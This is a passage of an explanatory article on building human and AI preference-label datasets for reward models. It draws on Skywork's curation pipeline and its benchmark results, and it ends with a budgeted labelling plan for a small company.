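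Language models first described each pair's task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and what a good answer needed. Annotators then used these notes, search engines and AI assistants, but made the final decision themselves. They discarded pairs they couldn't decide on. The researchers call the human labels "gold" and the language models' labels "silver".

The project then ran eight rounds of the same procedure:

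1. Train a Bradley-Terry reward model on the silver labels and test it on the gold ones.
2. For each gold pair, retrieve similar unlabelled pairs, and retrieve more of them where the reward model did badly. If p is the probability the model gave to the human choice, the number is 8 when p is at most 0.5, and otherwise 8(1 − p), rounded up.
3. Have several language models label the retrieved pairs, with similar gold pairs as examples, and combine their votes.

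Each gold pair the model got wrong therefore added eight new pairs, while each one it got right added four at 60% confidence and one at 90%. This directs more labels to the kinds of pairs the model judges poorly, but only if the gold set includes them.

The next stage covered most of the 40 million pairs without human involvement. If the best reward model from the eight rounds agreed with a pair's existing label, the researchers kept the pair without further labelling. They had language models label the rest. They also trained a second reward model on human labels alone, and used another filter to keep pairs whose labels agreed with this model and with either the first reward model or the language models.

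An experiment on an earlier version of the data compares scale with curation. It shows average benchmark scores as pairs accumulated over the eight rounds:

| Training data | At the start | After 4 rounds | After 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncurated pairs | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI without human guidance | 71.0 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
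| Filtered with human guidance, rejected labels reversed | 73.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Adding 12 million more uncurated pairs didn't improve on the starting model. A run on curated data passed the previous best open reward model after 290,000 pairs. That count understates the work behind those pairs, because the human labels and reward models used for filtering had shaped the whole collection.

How people labelled also mattered. Labels made from the prompt and responses alone raised the starting model's score by 0.4 points. Adding the notes raised it by 1.1 points, and adding the full instructions and tools raised it by 3.2. The three sets of pairs had differed by up to 0.6 points beforehand, so the 0.4-point gain could be chance. The 3.2-point gain is less likely to be chance, and it supports spending money on better judgements.

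The finished 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, against 73.8 for a previous open model with 70 billion parameters. The base model explains part of that lead, since a Qwen model of the same size trained on the same pairs averaged 79.3. Reinforcement learning gave more direct evidence, with a Llama policy averaging 40.9 on four benchmarks after training with the new reward model, 34.4 after training with an older Skywork model, and 33.2 before reinforcement learning.

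Skywork's comparisons include reward models only up to mid-2025, so they don't show how it ranks among those of 2026. On RM-Bench, which tests resistance to style, it scored 92.8, while the best reasoning-based reward model in the comparison scored 83.9. A combination of the language models used for labelling averaged 86.0 across the seven benchmarks, about the same as the reward model, and did better on tests of correctness. Fein and colleagues also found that the reward model penalises wordy correct answers, which the averages don't show.

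The project was less successful at wide coverage than at agreement. Information seeking and programming made up 73% of the pairs, creative writing 4% and role play 0.4%, and over 95% of the pairs were in English. Annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs, which raises agreement but leaves out many choices that depend on taste.

The researchers also give a $50,000 budget for a smaller project, but their plan would cost more than that. The 50,000 human labels at $0.50 each and 500,000 guided AI labels at $0.05 each use all the money, leaving none for the planned automatic checks at $0.01 each. Cutting the AI labels to 200,000 would leave $15,000, enough for 1.5 million checks.

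### Sending some pairs to people and some to AI

Skywork's figures suggest that a project can stretch its budget by dividing pairs between AI and people according to the kind of difficulty, rather than sending easy pairs to AI and hard ones to people. Unaided language models matched the project's gold labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones, while people without AI tools matched 81% and 76%, so people's advantage was about twice as large on subjective pairs. For hard mathematics or code, Skywork's researchers found AI more reliable than annotators who weren't experts.

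When given similar human-labelled examples, the language models matched 93% of objective and 84% of subjective labels. The gold annotators had used AI tools and AI-written notes, and the examples came from the same annotators, so these results don't show that the models are better judges than people. Newer language models may need less human guidance than those in the experiment.

Some methods in Liu and colleagues' survey choose the annotator as well as the pair, using an estimate β of how reliably each annotator follows quality. A label's information about a quality gap is β²p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the annotator prefers the better response. On a pair with a gap of 0.5, an annotator with β = 2 provides 3.3 times as much information as one with β = 1. That advantage disappears on very clear pairs, so the most reliable annotators should label the close pairs.

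A small model can also spread a few human labels over many pairs. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, the small model's labels count in proportion to its confidence:

weight = 2 × [σ(score difference) − 0.5]

A difference of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.10, and a difference of 3 gives 0.91. With human labels for 20% of the pairs, this method produced a better policy than ordinary DPO with human labels for all of them. The small model may average out individual annotators' errors. But each result comes from a single run, and another reward model judged the policies, so the results could reflect a preference shared by the two models.

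The main danger of AI labels is that AI judges may share the same preferences. Suppose three judges are each right 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority label is right 94% of the time. If they all make the same errors, they agree on every pair, but the majority label is right only 85% of the time. This may have happened in Skywork's tests. When two older reward models together decided which labels to reverse, people agreed with 60% of the reversals, no more than when the stronger model decided alone.

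Routing pairs by AI confidence can make this worse, because people never see the pairs on which the AI is confidently wrong. A developer should therefore also have people label a random sample of the confident pairs. If they label 400 such pairs and disagree with the AI on 5% of them, the standard error of that rate is about 1.1 percentage points.

### A collection plan for 20,000 labels

Suppose a small company is training an assistant for its customers and can pay for 20,000 human labels. It expects four kinds of request (emails, factual questions, spreadsheet formulas and business advice) and three lengths of response (under 100 words, 100 to 300, and longer). Together these make a grid of 12 cells.

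| Step | Pairs | Labels | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 200 | 750 | Its size |
| Test set | 1,200 | 4,250 | 100 pairs per cell |
| First training round | 8,000 | 8,000 | The total and the mixture of pairs |
| Repeats in the first round | 1,200 of the 8,000 | 1,200 | The share given to a second annotator |
| Second round, from the trained policy | 4,000 | 4,000 | Its size and having only one such round |
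| Repeats in the second round | 600 of the 4,000 | 600 | As in the first round |
| Check of the final policy | 300 | 1,150 | Its size |

In the pilot, three annotators label every pair and relabel 50 of them a week later. This measures agreement with a standard error of about 2.3 points, and the repeats show how stable people's choices are. In some pairs, a likely shortcut, such as length, should favour the worse response. Annotators then discuss their disagreements, and the company rewrites the instructions. The company also gives annotators tools for checking facts and formulas, a step supported by Skywork's experiment.

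Next, the company builds the test set from customers whose prompts it keeps out of training. Annotators label each pair until three agree, and the company keeps the pairs they disagreed on. With 100 pairs in a cell, the standard error is about 4 points, so the company can detect a serious failure but not a small one.

Most training pairs get one label, because the company already has prompts and new pairs cost it almost nothing. It draws half the prompts at random from customers' requests, which limits how far any kind of request can be underrepresented, and spreads the other half evenly over the grid. About a fifth of the pairs should compare responses of different lengths to the same prompt. These pairs link the different lengths, which is necessary under the theory of connectivity, but nobody has tested what share is best. The total number of comparisons needed is also uncertain. Gao and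 colleagues' reward models needed at least 2,000 to do much better than guessing, even with error-free labels.

After 4,000 labels, the company trains a first reward model and uses it to choose half of the remaining pairs, picking those expected to be most informative. It draws the other half at random to include pairs that this selection might miss. The evidence for selecting pairs by expected information comes only from simulations.

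A second annotator labels 10% of the pairs, and the original annotator relabels another 5%, in line with Ghafouri and colleagues' advice. The company uses these labels to decide what to buy next. If the reward model does badly in a cell where annotators agree, the cell probably needs more pairs. If annotators disagree and reverse their own choices, the company should look for unclear instructions or responses that are too similar. If they are consistent with themselves but not with each other, they want different things, and the company can't decide whose preference the assistant should follow by collecting more labels. This rule follows from what each measure means, but no experiment has tested it as a whole.

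For the second round, the company trains a policy against the reward model and collects pairs of its responses at several points during training. It then retrains the reward model on all the labels and restarts the policy from its original state. Anthropic's experiment with mixed data and Wolf and colleagues' simulation both support labelling the policy's own responses, but neither shows that these should make up a third of the training pairs.

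The last 300 pairs compare responses from earlier and later points in the final training run, and annotators again label each pair until three labels agree. The company should release the last version before higher scores stop producing responses that people prefer. It should budget in hours as well as labels, because long answers will take up much of the annotators' time throughout. At the reading speed de Langis and colleagues measured, and with typical lengths of 50, 200 and 600 words, the longest third of the pairs accounts for about 70% of the reading time.
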